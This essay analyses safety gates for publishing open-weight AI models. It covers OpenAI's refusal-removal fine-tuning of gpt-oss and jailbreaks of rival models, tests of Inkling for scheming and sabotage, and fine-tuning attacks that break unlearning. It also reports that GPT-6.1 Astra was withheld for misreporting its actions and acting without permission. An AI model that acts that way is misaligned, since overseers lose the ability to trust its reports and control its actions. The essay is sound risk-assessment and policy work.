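Wallace and colleagues compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. For biology, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse. They did no further training on the three open-weight models but used jailbreaks to get past refusals.

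### The biology and hacking results

Four of the biology tests came with scores from human experts.

| Test | Expert score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating biological threats | About 20% | The released model scored about 0 because it refused; the altered one beat the experts |
| Knowledge that experts rarely write down | 80% for the experts' most common answer | Every model scored below 80%, but above the 63% of an expert at the 80th percentile |
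| Mistakes in published laboratory protocols | 42% for the median expert | Every model scored lower |
| Mistakes in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Every model scored lower |

The altered model was therefore strong on written knowledge and weaker at working out why an experiment had failed. The first row also shows why it matters which version is tested, since refusals kept the score at zero and removing them raised it above the expert level.

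The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on unwritten knowledge and lower on the other biology tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) shows o3 ahead on unwritten knowledge too, and Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind. The study used a slightly earlier checkpoint than the card, which may explain the difference. Either way, the two models were about equal on that test.

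The biosecurity group SecureBio ran four more tests. On average the altered model did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser, although SecureBio judged o3 more reliable and thorough overall.

The hacking version improved little. On professional-level contest problems it scored three points below o3, and its gain over the unaltered model was within the margin of error. OpenAI also tested models on five simulated networks, and none of the models got through any network without help. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not help. Most failures came from general problems, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up too soon on a promising approach.

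Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to raise the hacking scores, and none added more than four points. They also estimated that an attacker would need about 367 attempts per problem to solve 75 percent of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone privately searching public code for flaws, but it would be risky against a live network, where each failure might alert the defenders.

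### The release decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even after this training gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in hacking. OpenAI then considered, for biology only, whether publishing the weights would significantly advance what open-weight models could do. It decided that it wouldn't, because on most of the tests at least one existing open-weight model came close to the altered gpt-oss.

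The altered gpt-oss would have looked like more of an advance if OpenAI had finished its work before Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found the altered gpt-oss generally better. The two newer models were released during the work, and OpenAI found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss.

The altered model also did significantly better than all three open rivals on the unpublished laboratory protocols, as did the unaltered gpt-oss. This is probably the most informative of the four comparisons, because the answers weren't on the internet for any model to memorise. Wallace and colleagues therefore accept that the release may have added a small amount of biological capability, and say their results contributed to the decision but didn't settle it.

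OpenAI had also tried to limit the model's knowledge of biology by filtering out hazardous material and cutting several biology datasets roughly in half. To check whether this worked, the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't cut in that way. The two did about equally well on biology, so the filtering provided little protection. The result also suggests that an attacker wouldn't gain much by restoring the missing material.

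### Thinking Machines' test of Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab followed a similar plan with less detail in July 2026, when it published the weights of Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* states that refusals aren't a durable safeguard for an open-weight model.

Its internal tests had three tracks:

- weapons and hacking, covering both what the models knew and whether they could put it to use in realistic settings
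- general misuse, including tasks in which the models operated software tools
- harmful requests paired with innocent ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio

Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, Far.ai for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. None found that the models would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allowed. Where safeguards were the issue, none found the models' safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of existing open-weight models.

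The company also trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran its weapons and hacking tests on them. These versions gave no new help and remained comparable to other open-weight models. Thinking Machines concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk, because people could already download models at least as strong in these areas and defenders were already dealing with those models.

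This attack was narrower than OpenAI's. The company describes training its models to comply, as in the first half of OpenAI's method, but not training them to become better at biology or hacking. If a model knows a subject but uses tools poorly, compliance training alone may leave much of its potential undeveloped.

The conclusion is also harder to check because Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists refusal scores but no scores for dangerous capability. On one test of adversarial requests, Inkling scored 78.0 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 36.0 percent. That difference matters to a business choosing a chatbot, but someone who alters the weights could erase it. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) also gives no scores for dangerous capability.

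Thinking Machines also relied almost entirely on marginal risk, whereas OpenAI also assessed whether its model reached its High threshold. Inkling wasn't among the strongest models, so comparing it with existing ones was a reasonable place to start. Thinking Machines accepts that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

### Why one failed attack proves little

Neither company's attack produced a model that it considered too dangerous to release. Someone else's attack still could, because other attackers may do better than the developer, and the tests or the threshold may be unsound.

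Many teams can attack the same weights, and the most successful one matters most. Suppose the danger threshold is a score of 50 and the developer's own attack reaches 40. If outside teams' scores also average 40 and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five, one team has about a 2 percent chance of exceeding 50. If 100 teams try independently, the chance that at least one exceeds it is about 90 percent. That chance falls to about 13 percent if the outside teams average only 35. Real teams copy each other's methods, so their results are less independent, which lowers both of the 100-team probabilities. The developer's failure to reach the threshold is therefore much more reassuring if the developer is clearly better at this work than the attackers will be.

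Attackers also have years to work on the weights. If the price of the same training halved every year, a $4 million attack would cost $125,000 after five years. Better software could help even without further training. The version OpenAI trained for hacking failed mostly because it planned poorly and misused tools, and a program that kept track of the plan and divided up the work might have fixed some of these failures. Wallace and colleagues list their simple tools and small training sets among the reasons they may have underestimated the model.

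Later progress also reduces the harm from an old release. By the end of 2026, an attacker had little reason to build a hacking tool on gpt-oss because GLM-5.3 was available and could build complete attacks without human help. The prediction that nobody will ever push gpt-oss past a threshold becomes less reliable over time, but being wrong about it also does less harm. A developer can't count on this when deciding whether to release a model, because it depends on other companies publishing stronger models, which is itself a safety concern.

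A government could spend 50 times as much as OpenAI's imagined attacker, but with that much money and skill it could also train its own model. A group with plenty of money but little experience of building models from scratch is more worrying, because the weights would make up for its inexperience.

Weak baselines can distort the result in either direction. OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training but left the rival open-weight models as they were, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. That error is a cautious one, because it overstates the risk gpt-oss adds. The comparison with o3 could instead understate the danger. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High in biology, so it found a result close to o3's reassuring. If that judgment was wrong, the altered gpt-oss may also have reached High.

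When gpt-oss came out, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought there was perhaps a 25 percent chance that it would in retrospect meet the High threshold for biological and similar weapons. He put the chance for o3 at 35 percent. He thought the tests showed fairly well that gpt-oss wasn't much better than other open-weight models, but he didn't think they ruled out its meeting the High threshold.

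His figures are personal guesses, and written tests may also exaggerate the danger because they don't measure the manual skill needed to grow a pathogen. But OpenAI had not directly measured how much the model would help a novice in a laboratory either. A developer that accepted his estimate and wanted to be 95 percent sure that the model would stay below High would not have released the weights.

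A finding of "no difference" is meaningful only if the test was large enough to detect a difference that matters, and Thinking Machines hasn't published the numbers needed to check this for Inkling's comparison. Suppose an altered model and its best open-weight rival each complete 30 of 100 independent tasks. They look equal, but at 95 percent confidence the altered model could still be up to about 11 percentage points better.

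Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, as saying that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Anthropic had this problem with a closed model, Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. Even after extensive testing, it couldn't confidently rule out that the model would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

### The case for releasing anyway

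Developers can reply that no test proves a universal negative, so a gate that required such proof would block every release. A developer has to decide based on the likely harm and benefit.

OpenAI has some good evidence on the first of these. It used its most effective internal training methods, which very few attackers could match, and the additional methods it tried on hacking barely changed the scores. That suggests its results were close to the limit of what the methods of the time could achieve. It also expected most differences in set-up to favour gpt-oss over the rivals, so a rival that still did better was probably more capable. If someone did eventually make gpt-oss more dangerous, they could probably have done much the same with Kimi K2 or Qwen 3.

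Thinking Machines adds that holding back weights harms safety in some ways. Researchers learned how shallow refusals are by studying open weights, and defenders need capable models to prepare for attacks. The company's rule is to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each step. It admits it hasn't yet worked out how much evidence is enough.

Greenblatt tentatively supported the release of gpt-oss despite his doubts. He roughly guessed that it would cause around 2,000 deaths from bioterrorism on average, but would still prevent more deaths than it caused over the longer term, so he was reluctant to endorse it strongly. Someone who shared his estimate of the danger could reasonably oppose the release.

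The strongest of these replies is that attackers could get the same result from rival models, but it works only if such rivals exist. If a developer's weights were clearly ahead of every other open-weight model, the decision would depend on the absolute threshold and on how far the developer trusted its own attack. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn against considering marginal risk alone.

A developer can account for much of this in advance. Before testing, it can specify the attacker's assumed skills, budget and time, as Zhang proposes. It can then keep increasing its own effort until the scores stop rising. For a fair comparison, it can give the strongest competing open-weight model the same malicious training as its own. It can also base the safety margin on how much better tools improved recent models in the year or two after release.

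## What follows when a model fails

When a model fails a gate, the developer does not upload it but must still decide what to do with the finished model. The table lists six options. The last column is a proposal for who may choose each one, since developers have published little about this.

| Outcome | What the developer does | Who could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Keeps the weights private | The gate's signatory, alone |
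| Repair and retest | Changes the model and puts the new checkpoint through the gate | The model team, with the signatory's agreement |
| Weaker version | Publishes a smaller or less dangerous model that has passed the gate | The signatory, as for any release |
| Hosted access only | Runs the model on its own servers, behind guardrails | The heads of product and safety, after testing the hosted service |
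| Staged release | Widens access in steps and publishes the weights only if the evidence supports it | The signatory, at every step |
| Waiver | Publishes the weights despite the failure and records why | The chief executive, with the consent of a board committee |

Only a waiver puts weights online that have failed the gate.

A company can reverse a decision to offer hosted access only. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service, most likely for business reasons, then resumed publishing its top models' weights with Qwen 3.8.

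In a staged release, each new step depends on what the developer learned from the last one. Thinking Machines suggests giving defenders early hosted access so that they can patch their systems, then letting vetted defenders train the model further and vetted researchers study its internals. The public would get monitored access before any weights went out. One possible step is hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train the model on the provider's servers. This lets them draw out more dangerous abilities than ordinary hosted access does, but the provider can still watch them and cut them off. (Thinking Machines sells such a service.)

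The company writes that these steps needn't end in open weights, but it hasn't yet worked out what evidence should justify the next step or halt the process. Without such conditions, a staged release only delays publishing the weights, because early users' findings can't affect the decision if the date is already set.

A weaker version can give the public most of a model's usefulness. Webster notes that Anthropic limited Mythos, a closed model, to organisations it trusted and then developed a less capable version for everyone else. With open weights, the developer also has to test whether someone could train the weaker version to match the original.

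### Who can stop a release

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The group can object to a release but can't block one by itself. Microsoft's 2024 rules were stricter on paper, since a Deployment Safety Board had to approve every AI model before publication.

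In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz wants many people to hold a veto. OpenAI's guidelines for approving training runs list the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and he would ideally add the board and members of the technical staff. More vetoes make it harder for one ambitious manager to push a dangerous model through, but they also block more harmless ones. If five people each veto 10 percent of harmless releases, independently of each other, together they will block 41 percent.

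Governments can also stop companies from publishing weights. Webster thinks China's government could certainly do so, and infers that officials didn't see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. He expects officials to act only when security risks that nobody can mitigate outweigh the economic and reputational benefits.

### What a waiver should record

In a waiver, the developer sets aside its own condition after seeing the result, when the pressure to publish is greatest. An exception is written into the rule beforehand, as with DeepSeek's provision for publishing models that match the best closed ones. The record of a waiver should let someone who wasn't involved judge whether the decision was reasonable.

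OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable) offer a partial model. As Mowshowitz summarises them, they call for recorded dissent, approval by senior leaders and a complete account of the remaining risk. A waiver for open weights could contain:

- the checkpoint, the suite version, the condition that the model failed, and the original result
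- the reason for publishing anyway, in a form that someone else can check
- an estimate of the harm if that reason turns out to be wrong
- the safer options that the developer rejected, such as hosted access, and why
- the names and roles of the people who approved it, and any bonus or other stake they had in the release
- the objections of anyone who disagreed, in their own words
- the later findings that would show the decision was a mistake, and the date on which someone outside the release team will look for them

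Suppose a model must fail all ten hacking tasks to pass a gate, and it completes one. A testable reason for a waiver would be that a named model, which anyone can already download, completed three of the same ten tasks when the same testers tried equally hard. "Competitors have similar models" would be a poor reason because nobody could test it.

In many industries, a company has to fix the problem or stop when its waiver expires. A waiver for open weights can't work that way because copies stay in circulation. It should therefore cover only one checkpoint, and the developer shouldn't treat it as a precedent for the next model.

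### WizardLM-2, April 2024

Microsoft researchers in Beijing published the weights of WizardLM-2 in mid-April 2024 and took them down within hours because they hadn't run a safety test that the company required. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* quotes the original report's description of the Deployment Safety Board's role. In an apology dated 16 April, reproduced by Android Authority, the team wrote that it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a check for abusive or offensive output. The team explained that it hadn't released a model for months and didn't know the new process well.

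Copies of the weights remained online after Microsoft took the model down. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had downloaded the model in the few hours it was available and had already uploaded copies to GitHub and Hugging Face.

WizardLM-2 8x22B may have been fairly harmless. OctoAI, which kept hosting the model, reported in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* that its average pass rate across nine kinds of toxicity test was 98.3 percent, compared with 89.5 percent for the model on which Microsoft had built it. OctoAI also gave an overall score of 92.9 percent for an older chat model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, but that model's nine results average about 98.5 percent, so the two models performed about equally well. OctoAI had a commercial reason to want a good result, and its tests covered offensive language, not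 weapons or hacking.

The cause was therefore a missing test, and nothing suggests that the model would have failed it. But the researchers were evidently able to upload the weights without the board's approval. A company can prevent this by giving the upload password only to someone who must see a signed gate decision before uploading.

Thinking Machines handled a missing test better in July 2026. It published Inkling's weights but only previewed the smaller Inkling-Small, whose weights it planned to release after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

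### OpenAI's open model, summer 2025

OpenAI delayed gpt-oss twice. The first delay had no obvious connection to safety. On 10 June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the model would come out later in the summer rather than in June, because the research team had done something unexpected that needed more time.

On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, Altman announced a second delay for further safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He gave no new date and pointed out that nobody can pull weights back after release. OpenAI published the model on 5 August.

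Altman didn't report that the model had failed anything, so the second delay, which lasted about three weeks, seems to have come from caution and unfinished testing.

### GLM-5.3, August 2026

Before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it had already measured the model's hacking skill at 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can attack hardened software. GLM-5.2 had scored 24.4 percent. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai acknowledges in the model card that these abilities developed faster than it had expected.

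Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that the company hadn't intended the model to get so much better at exploiting them, but the training rewarded that skill too.

Selected security partners tried the model first, in controlled settings. Wider hosted access followed, and Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed that no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. (Concordia AI works with Z.ai on safety policy.)

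Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks as a precaution, after seeing scores that worried it. It didn't announce that the model had failed a fixed test. The delay gave its partners a short head start, and Z.ai used the time to strengthen safeguards, though Axios notes that the company accepted it couldn't control how people changed or used the model after release.

The licence also requires some large companies to pass a security review by Z.ai before hosting the model, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*. The review could improve guardrails at big cloud providers, but it won't stop criminals who run the model themselves.

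### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a model held back because of poor test results, although OpenAI never planned to publish its weights. On 28 September 2026, the company announced that it wouldn't release the model. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised task and telling users what it had done.

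According to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes, the model wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe. It had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on both counts. It isn't clear whether "the bar" was a fixed score or an overall judgment.

OpenAI chose to repair the model, and hoped to train later GPT-6 models from the same base. GPT-6.1 Astra was also less likely than earlier models to give up when a task became difficult, and training it to ask permission more often could undo that improvement.

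OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back to meet its safety standards. The company accepts that its requirements slow down releases. This delay did the company relatively little harm because customers could already use GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old.

OpenAI could also have corrected or withdrawn GPT-6.1 Astra after release, since it would have kept the weights. If delaying a model like that is worthwhile, a company has even more reason to delay an open-weight model, which it can't withdraw.

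### The argument for blocking

The argument for holding the weights after a failed test runs as follows:

1. Nobody can recall published weights.
2. A failed test is evidence that the model is riskier than the developer had decided to accept.
3. A developer can end a delay whenever it likes.
4. So the developer should hold the weights until it has better evidence or a safer model.

The conclusion also depends on the delay being useful. Let p be the chance that the model really is too dangerous, H the harm that publishing it would do in that case, V the benefit of publishing it and c the cost of waiting. Suppose that further testing would reveal the truth, and that the developer would then publish only if the model was safe. The expected value of publishing now is V − pH, and that of waiting is (1 − p)V − c. Waiting is better when

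p × (H − V) > c.

If the benefit is 100, the possible harm is 1,000 and the loss from waiting is 5, the developer should wait whenever the chance of danger is above 0.56 percent. A small chance of serious harm is therefore enough to justify a delay when little is lost by waiting. But if further testing wouldn't reveal anything and the developer has no repair in mind, the developer takes the loss from waiting without any gain.

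### When similar models are already online

People who favour release often respond to the first premise by arguing that the marginal risk is small when equivalent models are already online. Those models reduce H, the harm that this release would add, but they don't make publication reversible. If H falls from 1,000 to 120 in the example, waiting makes sense only when the chance of danger is above 25 percent.

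This objection is strong for WizardLM-2, which Microsoft built by further training Mixtral 8x22B, a model whose weights were already public. An attacker who couldn't get WizardLM-2 would have lost very little.

It works badly for GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests. Kimi K3, the other leading open-weight model that August, scored 32.2 percent. In July, British and American government testers had found that Kimi K3 could not run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result, on any of 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks.

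GLM-5.3 therefore gave attackers capabilities that they couldn't already download. Three days after the model's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably accelerate the threat considerably. His company competes with Z.ai, but Z.ai's scores support the concern.

### When the suite measures the wrong thing

A failed test may also be weak evidence of real danger, which would lower p. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology questions in the WMDP benchmark, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. A model could therefore fail a gate built on that benchmark partly because it is good at guessing which answer looks right.

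Strict gates also fail many acceptable models. In the example of 100 models, 20 of which are over the 1 percent limit, the four-failure rule blocks nearly all of those 20 along with about 45 of the 80 acceptable models, so only 31 percent of the models it blocks are over the limit. Under the ten-failure rule, that share is over 90 percent.

A failure at the strict gate often means only that the developer hasn't shown the model to be safe. The developer would naturally test it on more prompts, which might take days, before starting an expensive repair. But a 31 percent chance of danger easily justifies waiting to release the model if the possible harm is large.

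If the test suite is as poor as its critics claim, the developer has a reason to improve it, but not to release the weights. A pass wouldn't have shown that the model was safe either, so the developer would still lack the evidence it wanted before release.

### What waiting costs

A developer that ends a delay still can't recover the lost time. If an open-weight model would have led its field for four months, a one-month delay uses up a quarter of that lead.

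Smaller companies may suffer most. Webster argues that open releases help Chinese startups attract investment and talent, and that a chip shortage makes it hard for them to serve customers while training the next model. Alibaba owns a large cloud business, so it can more easily earn money from a model it keeps on its own servers.

Withholding a model also deprives defenders of it. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during its security breach after guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests for help. Giving vetted defenders early access partly solves this problem, but a company that doesn't expect an attack is unlikely to have applied. Thinking Machines adds that a staged release must move quickly, or the defences people build with the model will be out of date by the time attackers have something better.

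These drawbacks are mostly modest when the delay is short, as it was for gpt-oss and GLM-5.3. They are a good reason to set a date for reviewing the decision and to give defenders hosted access in the meantime. They don't justify publishing a model that could help someone start a pandemic, unless the release also prevents a comparably large harm.

### Greenblatt's case for some dangerous releases

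In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimates that publishing the weights of such models would kill around 100,000 people a year on average, compared with keeping them behind good guardrails. He still thinks the benefits of publishing them would probably be greater.

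Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a huge disaster. Greenblatt estimates that COVID-19 killed about 30 million people and thinks open weights would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. A rise of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, and a rise of about 0.33 points would produce his full estimate of 100,000.

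He doesn't think ordinary economic benefits could make up for this. Valuing a life at $1 million to $10 million puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and he doubts that publishing the weights instead of selling hosted access would add that much to the economy.

His case rests instead on the much larger danger that AI systems will one day take control from humans, which he gives roughly a 30 percent chance. He expects about 20 percent of people to die from that and related causes. Open weights could reduce this risk by letting outside researchers study and retrain capable models, and by making the public more aware of what AI can do.

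On these numbers, expected deaths are about 1.6 billion (20 percent of 8.2 billion people), so a year of open releases would save more lives than it took if it reduced those deaths by more than about one part in 16,000. V would then be greater than H in the formula, and publishing would be right even if the developer knew the model was dangerous.

Nobody can measure an effect of one part in 16,000, or even be sure of its direction, which weakens the argument. Greenblatt accepts that open weights might also help outsiders build more powerful AI faster, which he thinks is probably bad. If that harm were slightly larger than the benefit to safety research, the releases would cause 100,000 deaths a year and also increase the larger danger.

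His conclusion also depends on the circumstances. He would expect much less benefit from open weights if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to their models, which a staged release can provide. He wouldn't accept the deaths if he thought governments and companies would handle future risks well. He expects open weights to become harmful once models can speed up AI research significantly, perhaps by half, or survive and spread on their own. He wrote this in June 2025, and open-weight models have become far more capable since.

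Greenblatt doesn't campaign for such releases, and he calls them unilateral and aggressive unless an impartial and legitimate body makes the decision. He also wants companies to keep their safety commitments or argue publicly for weakening them. So even someone who accepts his whole argument has little reason to grant a quiet waiver after a failed test. A company that agrees with him should set a looser threshold in advance and publicly defend it, including the deaths expected under it.

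### Filtering the training data

If the developer delays releasing the weights, it can use the time to repair the model. But more refusal training would do little to make an open-weight model safer, and unlearning is fragile too. Tse and colleagues cite work in which further training on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods.

Keeping dangerous material out of the training data seems to protect a model for longer, because the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They drew up a list of terms from 24,453 documents on biology related to biological threats, then checked every training document against it. About 92 percent contained too few of the terms to need further checks. In one version, the researchers used a small AI classifier to choose which of the rest to remove. In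 a stricter version, they removed all of the rest. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects.

The researchers then attacked the models by training them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps, over ten times as many as the best safeguards added after training had withstood. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly weakened circuit breaking, a rival safeguard that scrambles a model's internal handling of a topic.

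Even so, 10,000 steps is not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $140 at an assumed $4 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who could run 100 steps could probably run thousands, and think finding good training material would be harder. The people who built WMDP spent more than $200,000 on its questions and documents, and truly dangerous material might be much harder to assemble.

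Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well on questions about biological threats. Adding circuit breaking helped with this, but none of the models withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied passages. (An attacker who can find the right passage could also read it without a model, so the extra help may be small.)

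The results may not carry over to the largest models. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, over 100 times as many as the models in the study. Those models also handled only text and had no training as chatbots. Thinking Machines says a model with strong general reasoning might work out what the filter removed. OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss made little difference to its biology scores, perhaps for this reason or because OpenAI filtered less thoroughly.

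The method also suits only some failures. It targets a model's knowledge rather than its tendencies, so it wouldn't have been the right repair for any toxicity in WizardLM-2 or for GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its instructions.

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2 more training, including practice at hacking. Repeating that stage without rewarding successful attacks would have been a more obvious repair than starting again, and far cheaper, though a skilled team could have trained the model to hack again.

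Greenblatt guesses that filtering or robust unlearning might cut the risk from biological weapons by a factor of two or three. That would still leave between 33,000 and 50,000 of the 100,000 deaths a year he estimates. He thinks any company that publishes such a model should at least filter out virology data and push for better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

The main practical problem is that the gate comes after training. A developer that learns there that its model has learned too much virology would have to filter the training data and train a new model from the beginning. It therefore makes sense to filter before training and use the gate to check whether the filter worked. Tse and colleagues describe an approach that could avoid some of this retraining, in which developers train selected capabilities into separate modules and leave the dangerous ones out of the release, but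 researchers have so far shown it only on a small scale.

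## What a model card may claim from the tests

A model can pass its safety gate without being safe, because a developer can have good reasons to publish a model that will do some harm. Under a marginal-risk rule, a model that would help someone attack a hospital passes if people can already download another that would help just as much. The developer still shouldn't call the model safe in its card, because both models are dangerous.

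In a model card, passing the safety gate supports only the claim that the model met the developer's release conditions. People who read the card have other decisions to make. A clinic choosing a chatbot for its patients, for example, wants to know how often the model gives dangerous advice, and it helps little to learn that rival models are no better.

### Five kinds of safety claim

Most safety sentences in model cards make one of five kinds of claim. The examples in the table are invented.

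| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | "Graders judged 4 of its 1,000 answers harmful." | The checkpoint, test items, settings and grader |
| Comparison | "It gives fewer harmful answers than model X." | The same test for both models, and a gap too large to blame on luck |
| Absence of a capability | "It can't break into a company's network." | Enough tasks, and a serious attempt to make the model succeed, including further training |
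| Robustness | "It resists jailbreaks." | A list of the attacks, some of them by people who adapted to the model's defences |
| Process | "Outside experts tested it." | Who they were, what they tested, how much time and access they had, and what they found |

A test result is the easiest of these claims to support because it describes something that has already happened. Most overstatements are sound test results that someone has rewritten as predictions.

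### Four harmful answers in 1,000

Suppose a company sends its model 1,000 harmful requests and graders judge four of the answers harmful. The strict rule for a 1 percent limit allows at most four, so the model passes. The company then drafts sentences for the model card.

A model card may include the claim "The model gave harmful answers to 4 of the 1,000 prompts in this suite" as long as it also lists the suite version and the settings.

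"The model refuses 99.6% of harmful requests" is wrong even about the test, because an answer can be harmless without being a refusal. If the model refused 930 of the 1,000 requests and answered another 66 with general safety advice or instructions too muddled to use, its refusal rate was 93 percent. The muddled answers deserve some attention, since a more capable successor might give usable instructions. The claim also covers every harmful request, in any language and with any jailbreak, but the 1,000 prompts represent only the pool from which the company drew them.

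The claim "The model is safer than model X" needs a result for model X on the same prompts. Suppose model X gave nine harmful answers and this model gave four, all on different prompts. If the models were equally safe, each of those 13 failures would be equally likely to come from either model, and a split at least as uneven as nine to four in either direction would happen about 27 percent of the time. Model X would have needed at least 13 harmful answers to bring that chance below 5 percent. Even then, "safer" would be too broad, because the suite didn't test hacking skill or anything else outside its own prompts.

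Whether the claim "The model is safe to deploy" is true depends on who deploys the model and for what. It might be suitable for summarising a law firm's contracts but not for helping children with homework. The company tested the model only on single requests, so it has no evidence about how the model behaves with access to someone's e-mail or after a customer has trained it further.

The failing sentences can all be repaired.

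| Draft | Supported version |
|---|---|
| "The model refuses 99.6% of harmful requests." | "Of the 1,000 harmful requests in suite 2.1, the model refused 930, answered 66 harmlessly and gave harmful answers to 4." |
| "The model is safer than model X." | "On the same prompts, with the same settings and grader, model X gave 9 harmful answers. The difference could be due to chance." |
| "The model is safe to deploy." | "The model met our release condition for harmful answers. We tested single requests in English, without tools. Test it in your own setting before you deploy it." |

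A verdict on overall risk can be reasonable for a hosted model if the provider states what the verdict is based on. xAI judged in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) that the model presented a low risk of malicious use and loss of control "with these mitigations". One of them was a system prompt, a set of instructions that the provider places before every conversation. A publisher of open weights couldn't make the same claim, because anyone running the model can delete the system prompt.

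### Thresholds and the word "cannot"

OpenAI worded its main claim about gpt-oss carefully. It wrote in the model card that, in all three areas it tracks, the "default model" stayed below "our indicative thresholds for High capability". "Default" limits the claim to the model as released, "our" shows that OpenAI chose the thresholds, and "indicative" presents them as signs of High capability rather than a definition of it. But the sentence gives no scores, so a reader can't tell from it how far below the thresholds the model scored.

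The claim also covers only gpt-oss-120b, although the card is for two models. OpenAI may have assumed that the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, would be less capable. Smaller models usually are, but gpt-oss-20b scored 98.7 percent on one mathematics contest and gpt-oss-120b scored 97.9 percent when both could use tools. To claim that neither model reaches the thresholds, OpenAI would need to test gpt-oss-20b or say that it inferred the result.

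It is harder for tests to support a claim that a model cannot do something than a claim that it did not. In November 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek received an outside evaluation it had commissioned, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). According to its summary, the model can help people find and exploit software flaws but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. The tests could show only that the model did not carry out such an attack for Concordia AI's testers. A team with better tools, or one that trained the weights further, might get a different result.

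Thinking Machines wrote that its outside testers "did not identify" capabilities in Inkling that would add meaningfully to the existing risk. This is a safer claim than saying Inkling has no such capabilities, because it only reports what the testers found, and readers can ask how thorough the search was.

### Comparisons with other models

Thinking Machines was vaguer about its internal tests. It reported that in all three tracks the results for Inkling and Inkling-Small were "in line with other open-weight models", but it didn't name those models, give the scores or say how close a result had to be to count as in line. The phrase could cover a wide range, since two open-weight models, Inkling and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were more than 40 points apart on the adversarial requests in Inkling's model card.

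A model can be "in line with" other models whether they are all dangerous or all harmless. A more useful sentence would be "Inkling completed 12 of 50 hacking tasks, model Y completed 15 and model Z completed 11" (the figures are invented). Readers could then judge whether the models were alike and whether all three were worryingly good at hacking.
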